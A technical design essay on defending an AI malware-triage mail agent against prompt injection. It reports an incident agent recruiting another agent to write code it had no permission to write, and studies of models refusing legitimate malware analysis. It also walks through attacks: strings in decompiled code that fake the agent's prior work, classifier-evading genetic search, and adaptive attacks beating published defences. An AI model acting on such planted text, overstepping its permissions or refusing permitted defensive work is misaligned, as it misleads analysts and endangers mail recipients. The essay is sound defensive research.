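The framework, rather than the model, should attach the case token, so that hostile input cannot make the model switch to another case. Each case should also have its own process, and preferably its own VM. If the attachments arrive over eight hours and each case stays open for ten minutes, about 21 cases are open at a time. If a single process handled them all, an attacker who took it over would get all their tokens.

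| Attacker's aim | Hijack with the analyst's rights | Hijack with per-case rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read other people's mail | Every mailbox the analyst can search | None |
| Deliver malware | Release of any quarantined message | A false verdict on one attachment |
| Control company laptops | Commands on every laptop the analyst manages | None |
| Read case files | All files open to the analyst | The current case |
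| Steal credentials for later | The analyst's saved keys and tokens | One case's tokens and the agent's certificate, if the attacker can run code in the agent's VM |
| Keep access | Until someone notices and revokes it | Until the verdict, or one hour at most |

Per-case rights do nothing to prevent the false verdict itself, but an attacker who succeeds with one attachment gains no access to the rest.

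The ticket is the other weak point, because an agent can gain power through whoever reads its messages. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could read logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix that it had no permission to write itself. The incident ended well, and a person reviewed the code before it went live. But the incident-response agent read only internal material, whereas the mail agent reads what strangers send. If another agent acts on the mail agent's tickets, the designer should assume that an attacker could use that agent's permissions too.

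## Deciding which actions the agent may take

A valid token proves that a request comes from the mail agent and belongs to an open case. A hijacked agent has valid tokens too, so the tool mediator still has to decide whether to allow each request.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) argues that agents need rules that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. One is least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task requires. Another is complete mediation, which means checking every access, not just the first. Having a tool therefore doesn't give the agent permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be convenient, because people switch it off when it gets in their way.

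### Rules for each action

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests matching permissions to risk. The agent takes low-risk actions automatically, needs approval for risky ones, and may never take certain others. The study also recommends making mistakes recoverable. This is a good reason to treat quarantine and release differently for the mail agent, because an analyst can release a wrongly quarantined message later, but nobody can recall malware once the recipient has opened it.

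| Action | Harm if misused | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sample's strings and code | Hostile text enters the context | This case's file only, within limits on size and time | Mediator |
| Compute: unpack, decode, decompile | A malformed file takes over the tool | Named tools without free-form commands, in a container without a network | Mediator |
| Detonate | Wasted machine time and a misleading report | One run per case, on the detonation system | Mediator |
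| Query an outside service | A confidential document leaks | Hash look-ups only, with the hash supplied by the lab's software | Mediator |
| Write a ticket | False details mislead analysts or other agents | One ticket per case, in fixed fields, with text from the sample marked as a quotation | Mediator |
| Quarantine | Genuine mail arrives late | This message only; analysts can reverse it | Mediator |
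| Release | Malware reaches the recipient | A completed analysis, plus evidence that the sender did not write | Mediator, or an analyst in doubtful cases |

The agent has no tool for quarantine or release. It submits a verdict, and the mediator turns that into an action.

Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Trident* (2026), which presents a security design for agents, gives the example of several payments that are each below a limit but together exceed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar point about human approval, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. The mediator should therefore keep a record of each case, so that it can refuse a release if the detonation report never arrived or if the tools read only half of the file. It should also check for patterns across cases. If the agent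 clears 50 attachments from one unfamiliar domain within an hour, the mediator can hold further attachments from that domain until an analyst has looked at them.

### Design patterns that separate reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs based on this principle, all of which make the agent less flexible. The loss of flexibility is a particular problem in malware analysis, where the contents of a sample often determine what the analyst should do next.

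In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. This prevents hostile text in the results from influencing the model, but also means the model can't analyse a sample. The pattern suits the window where analysts type requests to the mail agent, such as a request to reopen a case.

A plan-then-execute agent commits to its list of tool calls before it reads any results. The mail agent could use its routine of looking up a hash, unpacking, extracting strings, decompiling and detonating as the plan. That would be enough for an ordinary fake invoice, but it would fail if the archive contained another archive, because the plan includes only one round of unpacking. Hostile text can also change the details of a planned call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has committed only to finding and moving files,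 but an attacker could still make it copy sensitive files to a public drive.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate, isolated model, which returns a tightly restricted answer such as yes or no. This works well for a queue of 1,000 attachments, because a hostile file can corrupt only the answer about itself. The step that combines the answers should be ordinary software or accept only answers whose format software has checked.

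In the dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in named variables, and the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. Malware analysis is possible but awkward this way, because the privileged model has to direct the examination of code it can't read and may miss anything it doesn't tell the quarantined model to look for.

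Code-then-execute takes this further by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance. The program can call tools and quarantined models, and it can branch, for instance to unpack nested archives up to three times, so it can handle any complication its author foresaw. Triage is repetitive enough that engineers could write and review one such program themselves, and the lab could run it on every attachment.

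Context minimisation removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it mainly against hostile text in a user's own request. In the mail lab, the model that writes the ticket could receive the recorded findings without the sample's raw strings. Instructions in the sample then couldn't affect the ticket directly, though they might already have distorted the findings.

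For the mail agent, the best combination is probably map-reduce across attachments, with a fixed program and quarantined models processing each attachment. Files the program can't handle would get the verdict "undecided" and go to an analyst.

### When the next step depends on the sample

An agent that investigates unusual files has to choose its next step based on what it finds, and most defences don't allow this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle such tasks.

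*Trident* extends the dual-model pattern with a third model, which writes the rules for each task before any model has read untrusted data. The planner learns about that data only through answers from a fixed range. A monitor, which is ordinary software, measures how much information each answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit, and a choice between eight tools carries up to three. The monitor also counts the information in failed queries and refused calls, because an attacker can cause these on purpose to send the planner a signal.

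If the budget for answers is β bits and the budget for failure signals is σ bits, then, with the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed:

number of action sequences the attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β + σ)

Ten yes-or-no answers with no failure signals allow at most 1,024 sequences of calls. Twenty choices between eight tools use 60 bits and allow more than a billion billion sequences, so the limit alone gives little protection in a long investigation. A second guarantee, which matters more in practice, is that every call in every sequence must satisfy rules an administrator wrote in advance. Both guarantees have computer-checked proofs, and neither depends on a model behaving well.

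*Trident* reports that agents using its defence completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack on a new 45-task benchmark. On average, this was more than with any other defence in the comparison. If the mail agent failed as often, between 260 and 460 attachments a day would go to analysts. The real number should be lower, because most of the benchmark's tasks depend on what the agent reads, and a fixed triage routine mostly avoids such tasks.

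### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, one of the defences in that comparison, labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow, an approach called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Microsoft has since added it to Microsoft Agent Framework.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The confidentiality label is "public", "private" or "user identity" (personal details and credentials). When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. For example, combining a trusted, public case number with an untrusted, private document gives an untrusted, private result. Model output follows the same rule, because nobody can reliably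 tell which parts of the context influenced a reply.

Before a sensitive tool runs, the framework compares the labels of the context with the tool's limits. These limits can prevent the tool from running in an untrusted context or set a maximum level of confidentiality. The model plays no part in this check, so hostile text can't bypass it by manipulating the model.

Microsoft's documentation illustrates the system with an agent that sorts bug reports. For the false invoice, with the sample's text visible to the main model, it would work like this:

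1. The intake service supplies a case number and the archive's hash. Both are trusted and public, so the context is too.
2. The agent looks up the hash. The look-up tool accepts only public data, and the framework allows the call. The service has no record of the file.
3. The agent unpacks the archive and extracts the program's strings. They are untrusted because a stranger wrote them, and private because an attachment could be a real contract. The whole context is now untrusted and private.
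4. The agent tries to look up the hash of the program it found inside. The framework refuses, because the context is now private.
5. The agent requests a detonation. The designer has listed this as safe in an untrusted context, so it runs. The report is also untrusted and private.
6. The agent submits the verdict "benign" and the framework checks whether it may release the message. The release tool does not accept an untrusted context, so the message stays in quarantine.

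The refusal in step 4 blocks a useful and harmless request. Since the lab's own software supplies the hash, the designer can safely let this tool run in a private context. The refusal in step 6 is correct for the false invoice, but it would also apply to the 900 innocent attachments, because any agent that reads a file before judging it has an untrusted context when it gives its verdict.

FIDES offers a partial workaround. By default, the framework hides untrusted text in variables, and a quarantined model without tools answers questions about it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer from this model even for a sensitive action, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. This is reasonable for an assistant that checks whether an email proposes a meeting, but dangerous for the mail agent, because the attacker wants to control the answer to "is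 this file benign?"

The release rule in the table of actions avoids this, because the agent's verdict can block a release but never authorise one alone.

Some of the framework's defaults also need changing. It treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted but public. If a programmer forgot to label the decompiler, a tool that accepts public data could send out text from a confidential document. The mail agent's default should be "private". As of mid-2026, the feature was still experimental and available only in Python.

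### What labels cost in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without policy checks and never against FIDES with policy checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
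|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures occurred because the model mishandled variables. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

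The absence of successful attacks is less reassuring for malware analysis, because Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything. A false verdict submitted through the usual tool would probably be one of these.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Flowsh applies labels to an agent's shell, so it is relevant when an analyst uses a coding agent to explore a difficult file. The effects of a shell command are hard to predict, so Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It holds back file changes until the command finishes, checks them against the labels, and checks each network request before sending it.

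In their attack test, Kim and colleagues assumed that once the model had read planted text, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Without a human approver, none of 40 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 58.8% of ordinary knowledge tasks, compared with 94.1% in a permissive sandbox.

Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data. The agent completed only 6 of those 27 runs, but all 24 of the runs whose data was either trusted or public. A suspicious attachment is untrusted and may be confidential, so the mail agent works with this same mixture. But it needs very few outside actions, so its designer can write a specific rule for each.

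### How much a person can approve

FIDES can ask a person for approval instead of refusing an action. If an agent processed 1,000 attachments a day and asked five questions about each, a person would need almost 14 hours to answer all 5,000 at 10 seconds each. If the mediator decided everything except 40 doubtful releases, the person would need less than seven minutes.

An analyst can read a command in ten seconds but can hardly judge a suspicious file that quickly. At five minutes each, the 40 releases would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which one analyst could manage, but the 5,000 questions would take more than 400 hours.

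People also get worse at judging permission prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because they stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to care, and Anthropic was making a case for its automatic alternative. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

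By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

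*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. A system that asks 500 questions a day may be less safe than one that asks five, because the routine questions use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one.

Labels can help by identifying actions that need no approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals needed for the tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo. With o3-mini, a basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on average across the benchmark. Simple labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed knowledge task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every action it could not guarantee to be safe.

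Kolluri and colleagues also let a user approve a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. For an email containing ten errands, the user makes one decision instead of ten. The mail agent should not offer this option, because approving a suspicious attachment before it is analyzed would defeat the purpose of the analysis.

An analyst who reviews 40 releases a day stays below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, but the testers did poorly even early on. If two of the 40 files are malicious and the analyst stops 17% of malicious files, the analyst would catch about one every three days, and the rest would reach their recipients. The approval screen must therefore show the analyst more than a command and a button. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have something substantial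 to judge.

For each release, the screen should show the evidence for and against, where each item came from, and which text the sender wrote. The framework should supply the labels so that the sample can't alter them. Approval should cover only that one message. Kim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet verified whether such information improves decisions, so the team should occasionally insert a known malicious test file into the approval queue and record whether the analyst stops it.

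The figure of 40 is also an assumption. Microsoft's framework has a setting that tracks labels without blocking anything. Running the mail agent in that setting for a week would show how many releases the rules would send to a person.

### Allowed actions taken for false reasons

Permissions limit what the agent can do, but they don't make its reasons true, as Santos-Grueiro's experiments showed.

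Suppose the false invoice contains strings that identify it as a supplier's billing program, and it detects the sandbox and does nothing during detonation. The agent follows every rule in the table when it looks up the hash, reads the code, detonates the file once and submits the verdict "benign". If the release rule counts a quiet detonation as independent evidence, the mediator delivers the malware, even though the sender controlled that evidence too.

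## Filtering hostile content before and after the model

The tool mediator checks the actions the agent requests, so a false invoice can get past it by misleading the agent. Filters check the text itself and try to keep misleading passages from reaching the model and harmful output from leaving it. They stop some attacks with little overhead, but in malware analysis they can also remove evidence, and researchers have broken most of the filters they have seriously attacked.

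### Where each filter sits

| Filter | Position | What it does | Problem in malware analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data marking | Between the tools and the model | Wraps the sample's text in labels that tell the model not to obey it | The model may ignore the labels |
| Stripping and shortening | Between the tools and the model | Removes or cuts long or strange strings | Those strings are often the evidence |
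| Pattern matching | Between the tools and the model | Searches for known phrases and formats | Misses new wording and flags harmless files |
| Trained classifier | Between the tools and the model | Estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection | An attacker can adjust the text until it passes |
| Second model as judge | Before or after the model | Reads the text or the proposed action and gives an opinion | Whatever misleads the first model may mislead the judge |
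| Fine-tuning | Inside the model | Trains the model to resist injections | Works best on attacks like those in the training data |
| Outgoing checks | Between the model and the tools | Block commands that look dangerous | Cannot recognise a false verdict |

Data marking costs almost nothing, so the mail agent should use it, but only as a supplement to the mediator.

Shortening is riskier because a long, unreadable string in the false invoice could be an injection or the scrambled program that the invoice unpacks when it runs. The filter can replace the string with a note of its length, hash and position, and keep the original for the static tools. If the invoice decodes the string during detonation, the lab can then compare the decoded version with the original.

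### Misleading strings that survive compilation

Compiling source code removes its comments, so an attacker who sends a compiled program has to put hostile text somewhere else. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) uses string variables that remain in the compiled program. The string then appears in the decompiled code that Ghidra gives the agent.

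The string imitates a record of the agent's earlier work, making it appear that the agent found a fault in the decompiler's output, reran the decompiler and received different code. That code belongs to a harmless decoy program, which the agent then describes in its report.

Crawford and colleagues tested this on the coding agent Cline, which ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and connected to Ghidra through the tool server GhidraMCP. They used a genetic search to find the wording around the decoy code, starting with a list of candidate phrases, measuring how likely each made the false report, recombining the best and repeating. The search needs the model's internal probabilities, so an attacker can run it directly only on a model they host themselves.

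The attack worked on all four test programs. One of them prints a greeting, but the agent reported that it prints Fibonacci numbers. The same four files also misled GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times larger that the search had not used. It found the greeting among the program's strings, but its conclusion did not take the greeting into account. In another case, it described the contradictory strings as leftovers from older code.

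The tests used only very small, non-malicious programs and did not include a leading commercial model. Ghidra cuts strings off at 2,048 characters, which breaks longer attacks and limits how complex the decoy can be. A human analyst would easily notice such a string. The risk is greatest for an unattended agent examining a short program, such as one that only downloads another.

### Pattern and neural filters on Ghidra's output

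In a second study, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) created 20 programs of this kind and tried to detect the injected text before it reached the model.

Their first filter searches for text inside angle brackets, because some models use such markers to separate the turns of a conversation. When the researchers changed the angle brackets to square ones, the filter flagged none of the 20 programs. The change also weakened the attack, but the attack still worked on 8 of the 20 programs with Qwen3-8B, down from all 20, and on 10 with GPT-OSS-120B, down from 13.

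The rule suits compiled C programs, where text in angle brackets is rare. It would be useless for the mail agent, because web pages are full of such text and many office documents store their contents in a similar format.

The second filter is a neural classifier. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, converts each text into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to estimate the probability of an injection. The researchers trained and tested it on 364 texts, 89 of them from attack programs. They then applied it to the 20 programs, which contain 24 functions with injected text.

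| Attack | Output that the classifier read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | List of strings | Caught 20 of 20 programs |
| Original | Decompiled functions | Caught 15 of 24 functions |
| Square brackets | List of strings | Caught 20 of 20 programs |
| Square brackets | Decompiled functions | Caught 17 of 24 functions |
| Hidden from the list of strings | List of strings | Missed all 20; 18 misled the agent |
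| Optimised against the classifier | List of strings | 20 of 20 passed and misled the agent |
| Optimised against the classifier | Decompiled functions | 13 of 20 passed and misled the agent |

For the optimised attacks, the researchers gave the genetic search a second goal, so it looked for wording that would both mislead the agent and get a low score from the classifier. The hidden attack used a simpler weakness: its text appeared in the decompiled code that the agent read but not in the list of strings that the classifier read. A filter should therefore check the output of every tool, in exactly the form the model will receive.

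The search had access to the classifier's scores, which a stranger sending mail to the lab would not have, so the 13 successes out of 20 are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The classifier's false alarms are harder to judge because the test set contained only about 55 texts. One in six alarms was false, but that represents only one or two mistakes on beginners' programs.

### What CAI's four layers stopped

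The most complete set of filters tested on a security agent comes from CAI, Alias Robotics' penetration-testing framework. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) had the agent examine web servers they controlled. In their main example, a page claims to report a vulnerability and includes an encoded command. The agent treats this as a vulnerability it has found, decodes the command and prepares to run it, which would give the server's owner control of the agent's machine. The sequence takes less than 20 seconds.

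Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 attack variants on CAI ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. Attacks that asked for a command directly succeeded 20 times out of 20, while those hidden in comments succeeded 7 times out of 10. CAI had already labelled the server replies carrying these attacks as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the agent trust the text more, but they do not report a comparison without it.

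They then added four layers of defence:

1. The agent's commands run in a container.
2. The web tool checks each reply for known injection patterns and labels the rest as data.
3. The framework refuses to write scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
4. Patterns and a second model check what enters the agent, and further patterns block outgoing commands that would leak data.

With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning describe this as complete mitigation of the tested attacks, but the result does not show how well the defences would stop new ones. The developers knew all 14 variants when they wrote the defences, and one rule searches for a phrase that appears in several of them. They themselves call the protection fragile.

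The paper also reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% but does not describe the harmless pages used to measure it. The average delay was 12.3 milliseconds, which seems too short for a call to a large model, so the second-model check probably ran rarely or not at all in that measurement.

The label in the design's second layer is much like the one that had already failed, so the other checks probably provided most of the protection. A single setting also turns the protections on and off while the agent is running, so in the mail lab, the filters should run where neither the agent nor a sample can change their settings.

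The third and fourth layers are useful for a penetration-testing agent, which needs to write its own commands. The mail agent has only six fixed tools, so it has no free-form commands to check. Its outgoing filter can instead examine tickets, for example to remove live links and make sure text from the sample appears only in fields marked as quotations.

### SecureCAI and the limits of its test data

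Fine-tuning builds the defence into the model. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model for security teams. It is unrelated to Alias Robotics' product CAI. Here "CAI" stands for Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The researchers then used pairs of good and bad answers to train the model to prefer the good ones.

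Ali and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against the untrained model and 4.3% of the time against SecureCAI. For injections in malware, the rate fell from 79.4% to 5.1%. Four types of attack left out of the training succeeded 7.9% of the time on average.

The test data are less realistic than their sources suggest. The paper lists 51,750 adversarial samples from sources that include company logs, VirusTotal and the phishing database PhishTank, and it labels only 3,240 of them synthetic. But the researchers describe making the adversarial samples by inserting attacks into clean logs, emails and malware, so the injections are artificial even if some of the files are real. The injections come from just 28 variants, three of which account for all 5,180 malware samples.

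The paper reports 51,750 training pairs and 51,750 samples in the main test. If these are the same samples, the 4.3% partly measures memorization of the training data. The 7.9% is the more useful result, but it would be hard to reproduce because the paper does not name the base model. Ali and colleagues also describe attacks adapted to their defence, but they score the outcome by how closely the answers resemble the written principles, so an answer with a false verdict could still score well.

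One of those principles is that the model should decline requests to reconstruct malicious code, even for defensive purposes. Reconstructing scrambled code is a large part of malware analysis, so a model that followed this principle strictly would refuse some of the mail agent's normal work.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

CAI's developers tested their filters on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a filter and change the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks adapted in this way to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

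The researchers used automated attacks that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and keep what works. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on defences against prompt injection in AI agents.

| Type of defence | Product or method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text, or repeating the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
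| Fine-tuning | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Trained classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Trained classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparing two runs of the agent | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two methods had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem either. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business instructions, such as a company policy that requires an extra step. A classifier strict enough to catch these would also flag a lot of innocent mail.

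MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the material it read must have prompted them. This check would not help the mail agent, which makes much the same calls for every file. An attacker who wants a false verdict does not need to change those calls.

On the same test scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Attackers may soon not need such skill. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks against it. Using the assistants this way raised attack success rates against three defences by up to 50–60%.

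He, Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to defences that learn to recognise particular attack patterns rather than whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task, and to training examples that come from only a few handwritten templates. SecureCAI's 28 variants are a larger collection but may have the same weakness.

These studies probably overstate what a typical mail attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power and let the automated search see the classifiers' scores. They also used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones resist injections better. In the mail lab, the sender receives no score and may learn only that the false invoice eventually ran on someone's computer. But a sender can buy the same commercial filter and practise on it. A filter trained on the lab's own samples reveals less to attackers,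 as long as its code and scores stay private.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth using against unsophisticated attacks. That describes Skynet and much of the malware text known so far.

### When the evidence looks like an attack

Developers of office filters can assume that an ordinary document rarely contains shell commands, threats or stolen passwords. Malware contains all three. A ransom note contains threats, and a script that downloads a program consists of commands. If a filter deletes this content as dangerous, the agent receives a file that is missing part of what the sender mailed.

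Ali and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With the filter, average accuracy on harmless inputs fell from 91.5% to 75.0%, and the score for explaining malware fell from 88.6% to 71.2%. Scrambled code is improbable by design, so such a filter will often reject the material an analyst most needs to see.

The model's training and the provider's safety filters can cause a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending computer systems in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

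Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Models also refused more often when told that the work was authorised, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% for other requests. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so a tendency for students to mention authorisation mainly in sensitive requests would not fully explain the difference. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them.

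The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but it is still worth repeating. Many designers begin an agent's instructions by stating that it is an authorised security tool. They should test the agent on known malware samples with and without that sentence before they keep it.

Refusals remain a problem in 2026. In April, Anthropic added classifiers to Claude that scan requests for high-risk security content before the model answers. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, when asked about a worm that steals data from it, returned a policy warning instead of an analysis.

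### Access programmes for security teams

Anthropic and OpenAI relax some of these safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, allows anyone to use its general models to triage security alerts but warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The mail agent does both triage and malware analysis. Approved customers get less blocking, in three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days.

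OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), its classifiers refuse approved defenders less often, including for malware analysis and reverse engineering of compiled programs. They still block requests for help with activities such as stealing credentials or deploying malware. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak project into Blue and Red tiers in August.

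The newest restricted model is probably more than the mail agent needs. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding vulnerabilities and developing fixes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first. In May, OpenAI recommended its general model with trusted access for malware analysis.

These programmes have conditions that affect the rest of the design:

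- **Data retention.** Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for customers who want no data kept. The mail agent reads real contracts, so the company may have to choose between confidentiality and fewer refusals. It could send only programs and scripts through the approved account, and documents through one without retention.
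- **Credentials.** Customers in Anthropic's Defense tier have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, which until then expire every seven days. Anthropic recommends a method that relies on the program's own identity instead, which suits the short-lived credentials of the mail lab.
- **Customers' files.** Approval covers a company's own systems. A security firm that triages other companies' mail has to apply separately, and Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves.

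Approval makes the provider more tolerant of the material but doesn't make the model better at resisting injections. Neither company promises that refusals will stop, so the quarantine rule for refused files still applies.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose 10 of a day's 1,000 attachments contain injections. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 files raises 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, and it lets one injection through.

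share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 19.8) ≈ 31%

An analyst who spent five minutes on each of the 29 alerts would need almost two and a half hours a day. If attackers adapted and the filter caught only 10% of injections, the analyst would still have to check about 20 false alerts a day but would find just one real injection.

The result depends heavily on how common injections are. The search of the open web described earlier found them on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the same filter would produce more than 2,700 false alarms for each correct one. If the assumed rate of 10 in 1,000 for the mail agent is roughly right, a filter is much more useful there than in an assistant that browses the web.

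Adding a second filter with the same error rates lets the lab choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed injections. If the lab responds only when both filters flag a file, it catches about 8 of the 10 injections and raises fewer than one false alarm. If it responds when either filter flags a file, it catches almost all 10 but raises about 39 false alarms. Both calculations assume that the filters make independent mistakes, but two classifiers trained on similar examples probably do not, and an attacker can optimise a text against both.

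Some false alarms also do more harm than others. If they are spread evenly across files, about 18 of the 20 affect innocent files and delay real mail. The other two affect malware that contains no injection, which belongs in quarantine anyway. The team should therefore measure false alarms separately for innocent files and for malware. A vendor's figure from office documents covers only innocent files.

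### What a hit should trigger

A program disguised as an invoice has no good reason to contain instructions for an AI analyst, so a confirmed injection is strong evidence against it. Koi Security's scanner flagged the npm package described earlier because of such text. But a single filter hit is more often wrong than right in the example above, and even a real injection does not prove that a file is malware. A security company's report may quote one, and a job applicant may have hidden one in a CV. The lab should treat the hit as a reason for suspicion and respond in this way:

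1. The mediator keeps the message in quarantine, whatever verdict the agent later gives. Only an analyst can release it.
2. The framework saves the original file, the flagged passage, the tool output that contained it and the name of the filter.
3. Hash look-ups, pattern rules for known malware and detonation continue as usual.
4. The agent analyses the file with a neutral note in place of the flagged passage. The static tools keep the full text.
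5. An analyst reviews the passage in its original context, with near-identical files grouped together.

Crawford and McClure propose a stricter response to a pattern match, where the system stops before sending anything to the model. This protects the model, but it also lets attackers easily prevent an analysis by including text that matches the pattern. Under the steps above, attackers would gain little from that, because the other tools would still examine the file and the message would stay in quarantine.

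If no filter flags a file, the release rule should not count that as evidence that the file is benign. The 13 programs that passed the classifier and misled the agent would also have appeared clean.

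## Reaching a verdict the file cannot dictate

Some files mislead the agent with false evidence instead of instructions, such as text that names a respectable software company. The designer therefore needs rules on what each piece of evidence can prove, and ordinary software to apply them.

### Five properties of a piece of evidence

Santos-Grueiro separates five properties of anything a tool extracts from a program:

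- Extraction integrity: did the tool copy or record it correctly?
- Record origin: which tool made the record?
- Payload origin: who controls the content of the record?
- Instruction privilege: may the content direct what the agent does?
- Evidential weight: which claims can the record support?

Suppose the false invoice contacts a server during detonation, and the sandbox logs the reply. A trusted tool recorded the reply accurately, but the attacker wrote it. The log entry therefore proves that the connection took place, but not that the reply's contents are true. The agent should not follow any instructions in the reply.

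FIDES would mark the whole log entry as untrusted, which is enough to stop it from triggering an action. But an analyst also needs to know that one part of the entry is a fact and the other is only the attacker's statement, which a single label cannot express.

### Three failures and how to provoke them

Santos-Grueiro's benchmark, RARE-Bench, measures what happens when a tool extracts something correctly and the agent then gives it a role it has not earned. It covers three failures:

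- Authority confusion: the agent obeys text from the file as if an analyst had written it.
- Evidence confusion: the agent accepts weak or repeated evidence as proof.
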